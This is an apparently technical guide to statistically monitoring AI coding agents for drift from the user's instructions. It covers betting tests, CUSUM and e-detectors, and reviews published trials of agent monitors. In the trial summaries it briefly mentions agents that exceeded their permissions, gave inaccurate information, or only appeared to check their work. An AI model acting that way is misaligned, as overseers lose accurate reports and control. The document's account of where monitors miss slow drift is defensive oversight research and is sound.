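Testing by betting limits the probability of a false alarm over an entire session, however long the session lasts. Unlike the earlier ways of setting alarm limits, it requires neither independent scores nor a collection of recorded sessions, but the user has to state what the average score should be at every step of normal work.

### Betting against "no drift"

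Suppose a script checks each edit, and in normal work a check fails with a probability of at most 5%. An imaginary bettor who thinks the agent is drifting starts with a wealth of 1. Let Xₜ be 1 if check t fails and 0 if it passes. Each check multiplies the wealth by

1 + λₜ(Xₜ − 0.05)

The bet size λₜ can depend on earlier results but not on Xₜ. Under the limits in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026), λₜ must lie between 0 and 1/0.05 = 20 here so that the wealth never becomes negative.

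If the failure probability is exactly 5%, Xₜ − 0.05 averages zero and the multiplier averages 1, whatever the bet. If the probability is lower, the bettor loses money on average. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) compares this to gambling at fair or unfavourable odds. Statisticians call the wealth an e-process because it is never negative and its expected value is at most 1, no matter when one decides to stop.

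With a constant bet of 4.21, a failure multiplies the wealth by 5 and a pass multiplies it by 0.79. These are the likelihood ratios for a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 25%, so each failure adds 1.61 to the logarithm of the wealth and each pass subtracts 0.24, as in the pass/fail CUSUM. Unlike the CUSUM, the logarithm never restarts at zero.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α in normal work is at most α. If a bettor who stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20 had more than a 5% chance of getting there, the expected wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. An alarm limit of 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5%, and *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) notes that this holds no matter how long the game runs. The user can test for an alarm after every check without dividing the 5% among the tests.

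The same method works for graded scores. If the normal mean is at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, each step multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(0.90 − Sₜ). For the eleven scores in the earlier CUSUM example, a constant bet of λ = 5 takes the wealth past 20 at the tenth score, one step before the CUSUM's alarm. That CUSUM would also raise a false alarm in about 35% of 400-step sessions, while the betting test would do so in at most 5%. However, the example favours the betting test because the scores fall almost immediately.

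### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires the claim about the mean to hold at every step, given everything that has happened so far, so a failure rate that only averages 5% over the whole session isn't enough. The scores don't have to be independent or normally distributed, and their spread can change.

Autocorrelation can therefore still cause false alarms. The accident-prone agent described earlier fails its repository check 5% of the time overall, but 81% of the time after a failure. Two failures in a row at the start of a session multiply the wealth by 25 and trigger an alarm, although the agent is working normally. A valid bet has to use the failure probability that applies at each step, which is 1% after a pass and 81% after a failure.

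A change in the type of work also breaks the guarantee if the test doesn't model it. In the earlier three-phase example, the average score is 0.80 overall but 0.70 during reading. If a bettor bets against a mean of at least 0.80 with λ = 3, their wealth reaches 20 after about 13 steps of ordinary reading. Using the current phase's mean in each bet solves this, as long as the monitor assigns the phase before it sees the score.

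The assumed normal failure rate also has to be right. If the test assumes 5% but the true rate is 7%, a limit of 20 allows a false-alarm probability of up to about 13%, even with independent checks. If the true rate is 10%, that probability can reach about 42%. Assuming a higher normal rate leaves a margin for such errors but slows detection.

### Drift that begins late

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes change detection as an extension of sequential testing. A sequential test is designed for data that are either normal or abnormal throughout. But a coding session often starts well and goes wrong later, after the bettor has lost most of the money.

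In the pass/fail example, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.144 per check in normal work and rises by an average of 0.225 once the failure rate is 25%. If drift is present from the start, the wealth reaches the limit in about ln 20 ÷ 0.225 = 13 checks. If drift begins after 200 normal checks, the logarithm has fallen to around −29, and the wealth takes about 141 more checks to reach the limit. Making small bets until failures become more common reduces the loss, but raising the bets after drift begins takes time.

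Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every step. If Lₙ is the multiplier at step n, the total wealth of all the bettors is

Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0

Bettors who start when the drift begins have their full stake, while those who started earlier may have almost nothing left. Keeping only the richest bettor gives Mₙ = Lₙ max(Mₙ₋₁, 1), which is the likelihood-ratio CUSUM before taking logarithms. Adding up all the bettors' wealth gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when both use the same limit, because the sum is never smaller than the maximum and so never raises an alarm later.

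The restart changes the guarantee to a lower bound on the average run length in normal work. By step n, the bettors have put in n units of money, so in normal work their expected total is at most n. If monitoring stops at the first alarm, their expected total at that point is at most the expected number of steps taken. With an alarm limit of A, the total at the alarm is at least A, so the average run length is also at least A. This proof doesn't require independence either.

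An average run length still doesn't give a session's false-alarm probability, but Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, also give the bound

probability of a false alarm within m steps ≤ m/A

For a 400-check session and a 5% false-alarm probability, A is 8,000 (400 ÷ 0.05). Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 25% then takes about 40 checks (ln 8,000 ÷ 0.225), no matter when the drift starts.

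| Normal checks before drift | Delay with one bettor, limit 20 | Delay with a new bettor at every check, limit 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 40 |
| 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 100 | 77 | 40 |
| 200 | 141 | 40 |
| 300 | 205 | 40 |

The delays in the middle column should be about three checks longer, because these estimates ignore the wealth's tendency to jump past its limit. The single bettor is faster only if drift begins within about the first 40 checks. If drift begins after 300 of the 400 checks, the session usually ends before the alarm.

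If the length of the session is unknown, later bettors can start with smaller stakes, so that all the stakes add up to no more than 1. A limit of 20 then keeps the probability of a false alarm below 5%, however long the session runs. With the stakes that Saha and Ramdas suggest, drift that begins after 200 normal checks takes about 56 checks to detect instead of 40, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time at which drift begins.

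The guarantee slows detection only slightly in the ideal case. For a shift of one standard deviation in independent normal scores, an e-detector with a limit of 8,000 takes at most about 18 steps, compared with 14.5 for a CUSUM with about the same session false-alarm probability. Allowing for an uncertain normal level slows detection much more. If the user tests against a normal failure rate of 10% instead of 5%, the delay in detecting a rise to 25% grows from 40 checks to about 97.

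Saha and Ramdas also describe a detector that doesn't need to know the normal level. It calculates the bettors' total wealth for every possible constant mean and raises an alarm only when the smallest total exceeds the limit, which means that no single mean fits the whole session. This would help when drift-free sessions have different averages, but the agent must first work normally for long enough to establish its level. A change from editing to reading would trigger an alarm just as drift would.

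### Learning the bet from successful and failed runs

Instead of choosing the bets by hand, one can learn them from examples of good and bad runs. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, do this to predict whether an agent will end with a wrong answer. A second model, the verifier, scores every step. The evidence after step t is the density of the scores so far among failed runs, divided by their density among successful runs:

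Mₜ = p_failed(S₁, …, Sₜ) ÷ p_successful(S₁, …, Sₜ)

If both densities are known, this ratio is an e-process for successful runs, and no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm in failed runs. The ratio uses the whole sequence of scores, so it allows for dependence between steps. If failed runs go wrong at different times, the exact ratio also averages over those times, much like averaging over bettors who start at different steps.

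In practice, the densities have to be estimated from labelled runs. E-valuator trains a separate logistic regression for each step, which estimates the probability gₜ that a run with these scores will succeed. If π is the share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

Mₜ = (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π)

An estimated ratio may not be a true e-process, so a limit of 1/α no longer guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most α. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record the highest value of Mₜ in each run from a separate set of successful runs. They set the limit from those values, with a margin in case the runs are unrepresentative. With their settings, a 5% false-alarm target requires at least 116 successful runs just to set the limit. They found that a few hundred labelled runs in total were usually enough.

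The researchers tested E-valuator on three mathematics datasets and three question-answering datasets, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The results for HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, show what the learned ratio adds at a false-alarm target of 40%:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score as a probability, limit 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
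| Estimated ratio with a version of Ville's limit | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated limit | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator kept false alarms within the target on all six datasets. On MATH, stopping the runs it flagged preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Methods that thresholded the verifier's score directly, with or without recalibration, needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

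These runs were short. At the 40% target on HotpotQA, E-valuator stopped failed runs after an average of 3.2 steps. In a coding session, the model for step 300 would take 300 scores as input and could be trained only on sessions that reached that step. The labels would also have to record drift, because a run can fail without drifting or pass its tests after breaking the user's rules.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) question whether a monitor needs to accumulate evidence over such short sequences. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's score falls below a fixed limit, so it is essentially a one-sided Shewhart chart. They set the limit from whole labelled runs and compared the monitor with E-valuator on mathematics problems and harmful conversations.

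The simple monitor caught a similar share of failures and raised its alarms earlier, typically about halfway through the mathematics solutions. Each method's delay is measured only on the failures it caught, so a method that also catches harder cases can look slower. E-valuator caught the most failures in one set of harmful conversations, and the simple monitor did best in the other. With the plain 1/α limit, E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral-7B.

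A single limit works well if one bad step makes the score drop sharply, but like any Shewhart chart, it is slow to detect small, lasting drift.

### A betting monitor on a coding agent

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a betting test to a real coding agent. They ran Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on the 300 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite, using 180 runs to learn the monitor and 120 to test it. The program that runs the agent recorded events such as tool errors, repeated actions and edits. The researchers searched 5,356 yes/no conditions on these events to produce seven rules. The monitor's signal is "on" at any step where at least one rule applies.

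In 90% of the successful training runs, the share of steps with the signal on never exceeded 68% after step 50. In about 40% of the failed runs, it never fell below 88%. The monitor bets against a share of 78%, the midpoint between these two values, and stops the agent when the betting wealth reaches 100. This takes at least 73 steps, even if the signal is always on, and about 190 if it is on 88% of the time.

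On the test runs, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failures and 3 of 22 successes, and saved 34.46% of the tokens. The design allowed about 10% of successful runs to exceed the learned level, in addition to the 1% false-alarm probability implied by the limit of 100. The observed false-alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 3% to 35%. Among the runs that continued, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all runs.

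The monitor predicts failed repairs from behavioural telemetry, so these results don't show how well it would detect specification drift, but the theory is more widely useful. For a yes/no signal and a constant bet, Chen and colleagues prove that the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the probability of "on" exceeds the reference level at some steps, as long as its running average stays below that level throughout monitoring. The guarantee therefore covers a short difficult phase after a long easy one, but not a long difficult phase or a short one at the start.

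They also calculate how quickly a wrong reference level weakens their bound. For the earlier pass/fail bet over 400 checks, allowing the running average to reach 5.1% instead of 5% raises the bound on the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 27%. The actual rate may rise much less, because the bound has to cover every form of dependence between checks.

### When the judge changes

A fall in a judge's scores may mean that the agent is drifting or that the judge has become stricter. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li separates the two using a set of items that people have already scored. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one of them at random. The items and their human scores stay fixed, so any change in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

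Li bets against the claim that the average gap is the same as at the start, using a separate bettor for each scoring criterion and each direction. An e-process suits this setting unusually well because the assumption about the mean holds by design. The original judge has scored the entire set, so its average gap is known exactly, and random selection keeps the expected gap at that value on every draw. In a coding session, the agent's normal score is not known with that certainty.

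The experiments used two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 for assistants' answers and TL;DR for summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, and the judge rescored one of 200 human-labelled items after every five. After item 300, the judge either switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash or received a stricter prompt. Li compared three detectors on the same gaps, with 60 streams for each condition:

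| Dataset | Detector | False alarms without a change | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| HelpSteer2 | Repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| HelpSteer2 | Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| TL;DR | e-process | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| TL;DR | Repeated z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| TL;DR | Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% |

The z-test compares the average gap in a recent window with the original average. Its 5% error rate applies to a single test, but the monitor repeats it after every new gap and stops at the first significant result. On HelpSteer2, 16 of 60 alarms came before the judge had changed.

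The Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the CUSUM, met its 10% false-alarm target after calibration on 60 unchanged streams. But its 8% detection rate for the lenient judge on HelpSteer2 was no higher than its false-alarm rate. Its allowance may have been larger than this small shift, which would cause the same problem in a CUSUM, so a chart tuned to smaller shifts might still detect it.

The e-process was reliable but slow. On HelpSteer2, it detected the lenient judge after a median of 498 items, of which about 100 were rescored. At the same rate, a 400-step session would supply only 80 rescored items. A team could instead run one test across all its sessions, using saved coding steps that people have checked against the user's rules. People would need to relabel those steps if the team's interpretation of the rules changed.

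After the main monitor reports a decline, Li's method waits for up to 300 more items to determine the cause. If the test on the human-labelled items also raises an alarm by then, the method attributes the decline to a change in the judge. On HelpSteer2, it correctly identified the judge change in 110 of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt. In half of those runs the monitored system had also become worse, which the method doesn't test for until the judge has a new baseline.

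### Choosing a test

If a user has dozens of recorded drift-free sessions, they can replay them to set a CUSUM's limit. This is usually the better choice because the false-alarm rate then doesn't depend on specifying the right mean for every step. An e-detector's limit can be set the same way, but it then depends on the recordings instead of the betting guarantee.

An e-detector, with its guaranteed limit on false alarms, is more useful when there are few recordings but the user can say what failure rate is acceptable. For instance, a user may accept that up to 5% of edits break a rule checked by a script. An agent that exceeds this rate deserves attention even if it has always worked that way, so the e-detector tests against the user's rate instead of the agent's usual one. The script should check only the latest edit, since otherwise an old violation left in the repository would count as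 a new failure each time.

A single e-process works best when the user knows when drift might begin. After correcting an agent, the user can start a new bettor with a limit of 20. If the failure rate is still 25%, the user can learn this in about 13 checks, instead of about 40 with the e-detector. The monitor could also start a bettor after each compaction. In a session with five compactions, bettors with a limit of 100 would each have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, for a total of at most 5%. They would detect the same drift in about 20 checks if it began right after a compaction, but would take longer if it began later, because the latest bettor would already have lost money.

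## Testing a chart on recorded sessions: the results so far

Nobody appears to have published a test of a drift score, chart and alarm limit together on real coding sessions labelled for specification drift. The closest trials cover agents that loop or abandon their goal, chatbots that lose track of a running account, and agents whose runs end in failure.

### What a sound test needs

The test requires two sets of recorded sessions, and the user must not have used either to choose the score, the chart or the limit. The user measures false alarms on the first set, which contains no drift, and detection delay on the second, where the step at which drift begins is known.

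If none of 59 drift-free sessions raises an alarm, the 95% upper bound on the session false-alarm probability is 5%, from the formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with n = 59. If one session does raise an alarm, reaching the same bound takes 93 sessions. A chart with a true false-alarm probability of exactly 5% has only a 5% chance of getting through 59 sessions without an alarm, and one with a true probability of 1% has a 55% chance.

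An alarm that comes before the drift begins is a false alarm, even if the agent drifts later. Şenol follows this rule and counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns after the drift begins. Without this deadline, a chart that raised alarms at random would eventually "detect" most drifts in long sessions.

A chart's detection delay is hard to interpret without the share of drifts it catches. Itkin's hallucination detector had a delay of 11 to 13 tokens for the hallucinations it caught, but 56 to 66 tokens when the missed ones were included.

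The false-alarm rate should be the share of sessions with at least one false alarm. Itkin's detector had an average run length of 100 tokens before a false alarm, but the texts averaged about 120 tokens. If false alarms come at a constant rate, it would raise at least one in about 70% of texts without hallucinations. For the same reason, a test on 40-step sessions provides little evidence about false alarms in 400-step sessions.

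### Sessions that end before an alarm

Most drift-free sessions end without an alarm, which makes the average run length hard to estimate. Averaging the alarm times from only the sessions that had alarms greatly underestimates it. For example, the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 7.1 has an average run length of about 7,800 steps in ideal conditions, but in 400-step sessions its few false alarms would come at step 198 on average.

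Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, borrow a solution from medical statistics, where a study often ends while some patients are still alive. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses what is known about those patients, namely that they survived at least that long. For a chart, "survival" means that a session has not yet raised an alarm:

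S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all alarm times tⱼ up to t

Here dⱼ is the number of sessions that raise their first alarm at step tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number still running without an alarm just before it. A session that later drifts also contributes, because its steps before the drift are normal. Suppose a user has six sessions:

| Session | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | False alarm at step 100 |
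| B | Ends at step 150 without an alarm |
| C | False alarm at step 200 |
| D | Drift begins at step 250, no alarm before then |
| E | Ends at step 300 without an alarm |
| F | Ends at step 400 without an alarm |

At step 100, one of six sessions raises an alarm, so S falls to 5/6, or 0.83. Session B has ended by step 200, when one of the four remaining sessions raises an alarm and S falls to 0.83 × 3/4, or 0.63. The area under the curve of S up to step 400 gives an estimated average run length of 100 + 83 + 125 = 308 steps, whereas the average of the two alarm times is 150. The detection delay can be estimated the same way, with steps counted from the start of the drift.

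Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that cutting sessions short never biases their estimate more than it biases the simple average. However, their estimate still doesn't cover steps beyond the longest session. For the CUSUM with an average run length of 7,800 steps, the area under the curve up to step 400 is only about 390. The height of the curve is more useful here, since 1 − S(400) estimates the chance of a false alarm within 400 steps.

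The method also assumes that a session's length is independent of when the chart would have raised an alarm. Recorded coding sessions may break this assumption, because a developer who sees the agent drifting may stop it shortly before the chart would have reacted. Miyagawa and Ebihara warn that the bias rises sharply in such cases. In a planned test, it is safer to let drifting sessions run to a fixed length.

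### A CUSUM on agent telemetry

Sunny Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* is the largest trial of a CUSUM on agents. It covers 2,823 recorded runs by three small open-weight models (Qwen2.5 7B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B) and by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents looked up information and called real and simulated tools, but did no coding.

The monitor records three groups of measurements at each step: a numerical fingerprint of the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details of the action, such as the tool and the length of the output. A small network trained only on healthy runs forecasts the next step's values from the earlier ones. A step's "surprise" increases with the forecast error. Each group has its own CUSUM of surprise, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest of the three passes a limit. Dubey sets that limit by replaying a separate set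 of healthy runs, usually allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 5%.

To know when each failure began, Dubey injected faults at known steps. The share that the monitor caught varied widely across nine collections of runs:

| Injected fault | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Goal drift | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed tool results | 5–50% |
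| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

Goal drift is the fault most like specification drift, and the result for it looks encouraging, but the goal changes in that test were abrupt. In Dubey's tests, no monitor based on the surprise of individual steps detected slow drift. Only a measure of the run's consistency with itself responded to it, and the response was weak. Much of this is because the forecast follows the drift, as in the forecast-error charts described earlier, which leaves the CUSUM almost no error to add up.

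Even when a fault is abrupt, a CUSUM monitor needs time to accumulate evidence of it. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a memoryless one that only measures how unusual each step's values are. Over 1,002 runs with injected faults, the CUSUM monitor caught 9 percentage points more of the faults when at most three steps remained after the fault, and 40 points more when at least nine remained. The number of steps left also explains most of the difference in detection rates between two models. The CUSUM monitor caught 38% of faults with Gemini and 57% with Qwen, but the median number of steps left after the fault was four for Gemini and eight for Qwen. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, it caught 53% with Gemini and 56% with Qwen.

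The limit and the forecasting model did not transfer to another language model. Dubey trained the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and faults. The monitor's scores separated healthy from faulty runs no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.527, and the monitor raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. When it was retrained on healthy Llama runs, the AUC was 0.885. A user who switches a coding agent to a new model should expect to collect data for a new reference period.

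Dubey also tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a benchmark that other researchers built from runs by groups of cooperating agents. The AUC was 0.745, but with false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor caught only 4.8% of 771 failed runs, about what flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. Most of these failures left no time for detection, since 61% of the runs ended within three steps of the first error. Only 53 runs continued for at least nine steps after the first error, and the monitor caught 51% of those. On ATBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs, it caught 31% of the unsafe runs, including 51% of those where the agent exceeded its permissions but only 4% of those where the agent gave inaccurate information.

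Failures that occurred without injection were even harder to detect. Thirty runs at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, produced 11 failures. The agent made up a number in three of these, and the monitor caught one of the three. In later runs at the same temperature, the monitor raised false alarms on 36% of the healthy ones.

Simple programs did better than the monitor where they applied. Dubey wrote checks that recalculate the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received, and compared them with the monitor on the same runs:

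| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recalculated total and similar checks | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| The same, plus a check that the agent made every required call | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which gives them an advantage. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the required calls included, and raised no false alarms in the 64 correct runs. By the formula above, their false-alarm probability is at most 4.6%. The monitor's false-alarm rate of 17% is well above its usual limit of 5%. Small reference sets may be one reason. Dubey required a minimum of 15 healthy runs, but guaranteeing the 5% limit requires at least 19.

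The study also reports a higher figure, 70.7% of failures caught at a 4.4% false-alarm rate, on simulated telemetry. A program wrote the measurements for each type of failure, so this result shows that the method can recover a pattern someone put in the data, but not how often real agents produce such a pattern.

### Falling accuracy in 100-turn conversations

Şenol's trial uses much longer records. In each conversation, a user reports events in a budget, a set of warehouses, a laboratory or a project, and each turn ends with a question that has an exact answer. The trial ran GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all much less capable than current models, through 30 conversations of 100 turns each under two conditions. In one, the model received the whole conversation so far, and in the other, a program replaced the history with an exact summary of the current state.

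| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Exact summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions can't explain the collapse. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10–14% with the full history, compared with 82–86% with the summary. However, the summary changed several things at once: it was shorter, it left out the model's earlier mistakes, and it was always right, unlike a summary that a model writes during context compaction.

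A live monitor usually has no correct answer to compare against, so Şenol examined scores that don't require one. Stability measures how similar several replies to the same question are. For GPT-4o-mini with the full history, it rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, so a chart of stability would have moved away from its alarm limit as the answers got worse. Coherence, which is high if consecutive reasoning steps don't contradict each other, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but most of the accuracy loss came before it changed much. Once a model has the wrong figures in its record, it can reason from them consistently.

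The collapse also left no drift-free sessions for calibrating the charts. Accuracy fell even in the conversations with constant difficulty, which were meant to serve that purpose, and for most settings no limit on the accuracy chart kept false alarms to 5%. Şenol therefore tested the charts on conversations with the exact summary, where the only changes were scheduled increases or decreases in difficulty. Each model had 18 conversations with such changes and 12 without.

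Şenol developed the settings on GPT-4o-mini and fixed them before testing Llama-3 and Gemma. A CUSUM of accuracy over the last 20 turns caught 6 of 18 changes with Llama-3 and 1 of 18 with Gemma within 33 turns. A simple limit on coherence caught 11 with Llama-3 and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without a change. The changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, less than the drop Şenol's simulated detectors needed to catch a change in a single conversation.

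The CUSUM also couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, because it needed 20 turns to fill its window and then skipped the next 20 values. Two of the three schedules had their first change at turn 34. After seeing these results, Şenol tried a CUSUM on the individual answers, with turns 1 to 30 as the reference period. It detected 13 of 18 changes with GPT-4o-mini, 14 with Llama-3 and 15 with Gemma. This large improvement supports the earlier advice to give a CUSUM individual results instead of a moving average.

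But the limit again did not transfer between models. It came from GPT-4o-mini, where none of the 12 unchanged conversations raised an alarm, and with Llama-3 it gave false alarms in 3 of 12. The new chart also uses accuracy, which Şenol could compute only because each question had a known answer. When applied to coherence instead, the same chart caught only 5, 5 and 8 of the 18 changes.

Pooling conversations improved detection. A CUSUM of the average accuracy across six conversations detected all three schedules with both Llama-3 and Gemma. However, two groups of unchanged conversations per model, one of which raised an alarm, are too few to tell whether the false-alarm rate was acceptable.

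A coding agent can get a calculation wrong while following every instruction, so accuracy doesn't measure compliance. The closest equivalent to accuracy scoring for a coding session is a set of scripted rule checks, which also give a reliable pass or fail at each step.

### Good rankings with poor alarms

Huang and colleagues tested their failure monitor on four benchmarks, including TerminalBench, where agents work on a command line. The monitor reads each step's action and result and estimates the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. They trained it on thousands of runs with known outcomes. The table gives the results for predicting failure within three steps, with a false-alarm limit of 10%.

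| Benchmark | Ranking score (AUPRC) | AUPRC of an uninformative score | False alarms | Failed runs caught | Average share of the run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.836 | 0.298 | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.699 | 0.087 | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench | 0.591 | 0.087 | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench | 0.556 | 0.070 | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how consistently steps shortly before a failure score higher than other steps. The monitor has its highest AUPRC on WebArena, but its alarms perform worst there. The high AUPRC is partly due to short runs, in which many steps are close to a failure. AUPRC also pools every step of every run, while the alarm limit depends on the highest score in each successful run. A monitor can therefore rank most steps well and still need a high limit, because many successful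 runs contain one high-scoring step. An earlier version of the monitor had an AUPRC of 0.900 on WebArena but raised an early alert in less than 1% of failed runs.

The last column counts missed failures as zero. On TerminalBench, where runs average 37 steps, 22.4% is roughly eight steps. One of the simpler methods caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks and would have ranked first on detection alone, but it caught them with only 4–8% of the run left.

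When Huang and colleagues trained the TerminalBench monitor to predict failure at any later point, it caught fewer failed runs (87.9%) but raised the alarm with 62% of the run left on average. Some of that early warning may come from recognising hard tasks rather than bad work, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks, all of which appear in the training data. They have not measured how the monitor performs on new tasks or agents, and it predicts failure rather than drift.

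### A trial with labelled departures from the task

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing for specification drift. It uses 81 runs built to start normally and then leave the user's task at a marked step, for instance when the agent takes on a wider role or pursues a related goal. Every later step still looks reasonable on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the runs, which cover desktop work, financial documents and clinical records.

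A second model reads each step together with the task and the earlier steps, and fills in a fixed form. A program turns the form into three numbers between 0 and 1 for how far the agent has departed from its role, its goal and the available evidence, and combines them into a score uₜ. It then accumulates the scores:

sₜ = γsₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where γ is a constant below 1. Multiplying sₜ by 1 − γ gives an EWMA with λ = 1 − γ, so this part of the monitor is an EWMA chart on a different scale. It can also raise an alarm on a single high score or a rapid deterioration.

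With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B as the second model, the F1 score for drift, which combines the share of drifting runs caught with the share of alarms that were right, was above 93% on all three types of task. At least 95.8% of normal runs raised no alarm. These are by far the best results in any of the trials, but the runs averaged only 7.9 steps, a fraction of the length of a typical coding session. There were only 80 normal runs, so even with no false alarms, the upper bound on the probability of a false alarm in runs this short would have been 3.7%. An alarm at any step counted as a detection, even if it came before the drift began, and the main results don't give the delay between the start of drift and the alarm.

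He et al. tested their drift score by keeping each run unchanged but replacing its task with a different one. A score that compares the work with the instructions should then show a large departure, and theirs did, with AUCs between 0.962 and 0.999. Users of coding agents could run the same test by scoring a recorded session against the rules from another project. If the score hardly changes, it is measuring something other than compliance.

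The monitor did far worse on 87 runs in which the agent kept working after finishing the task or only appeared to check its work. The median F1 across models and task types was 18.2%, though F1 reached 98.4% for desktop tasks with GPT-4o, where the screen shows whether the task is done. Coding sessions also leave visible evidence in changed files and test results, which may help the monitor detect these failures.

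### Where the trials conflict

The results differ on how much a chart gains from memory, meaning evidence accumulated over time. Dubey found a large benefit when many steps followed the fault. Itkin compared delays in detecting hallucinations at the same false-alarm rate. Without memory, a simple linear score of single tokens took 31 tokens and a more flexible score took 18. Adding memory cut the delay to between 11 and 13, so most of the gain came from the better score. In Huang and colleagues' trial, memory raised the AUPRC by 2.4 points on WebArena but lowered it by 1.8 on TerminalBench, although AUPRC doesn't measure delay.

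These findings differ from one another, but in ways that largely fit the theory. Accumulating evidence on a chart adds little when a single step already gives strong evidence. When the evidence in each step is weak, a chart needs many steps, and most of these runs were too short. A CUSUM should help most with slow specification drift over hundreds of steps, but none of the trials tested that case with a score that compares the work with fixed instructions.

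Results for language-model judges also look contradictory. In Dubey's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all 21 cases of goal drift and raised false alarms on 5.2% of healthy cases. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro did little better than chance when Huang and colleagues asked it to predict failures on TerminalBench. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports that on AFTraj-2K, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised false alarms on 43.2% of safe runs and GPT-4.1 on 85.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose had a false-alarm rate of 2.4% and identified the right step in 59.5% of failed runs.

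The difference is probably because a judge can tell from the record whether an agent has abandoned a stated goal, but has to guess about the future to predict whether a run will fail. Monitoring for specification drift requires only the first, easier judgment. However, there were only twenty-one cases, and they involved abrupt changes of goal.

### Coding sessions with usable labels

Several collections of coding sessions have labels that resemble specification drift. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) examines 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and labels a run "scope drift" when the agent writes to files outside a reference set. The reference set comes from other solutions, not from the user's instructions, so an agent that solves the problem in a different file gets the same label as one that ignores a boundary.

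*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* finds "behavioral drift" in 78% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 86% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The label covers several warning signals, of which violating the repair plan is only one. Some successful runs also left the plan, apparently to good effect. If a chart were tested against this label, few runs without drift would be left for measuring false alarms, and some of the drift it detected would be useful work.

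Saebo and colleagues label compliance with a stated instruction, but each of their runs has only 12 requests and therefore gives at most 12 points on a chart. Ding and colleagues followed real coding sessions for up to 1,500 steps and found that when a change in persona appeared varied by model. It was present at step 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, appeared between steps 5 and 25 for Sonnet 4.6, and never appeared for Opus 4.1. If compliance varies in the same way, a test that introduces drift at one fixed step would give a misleading estimate of detection delay.

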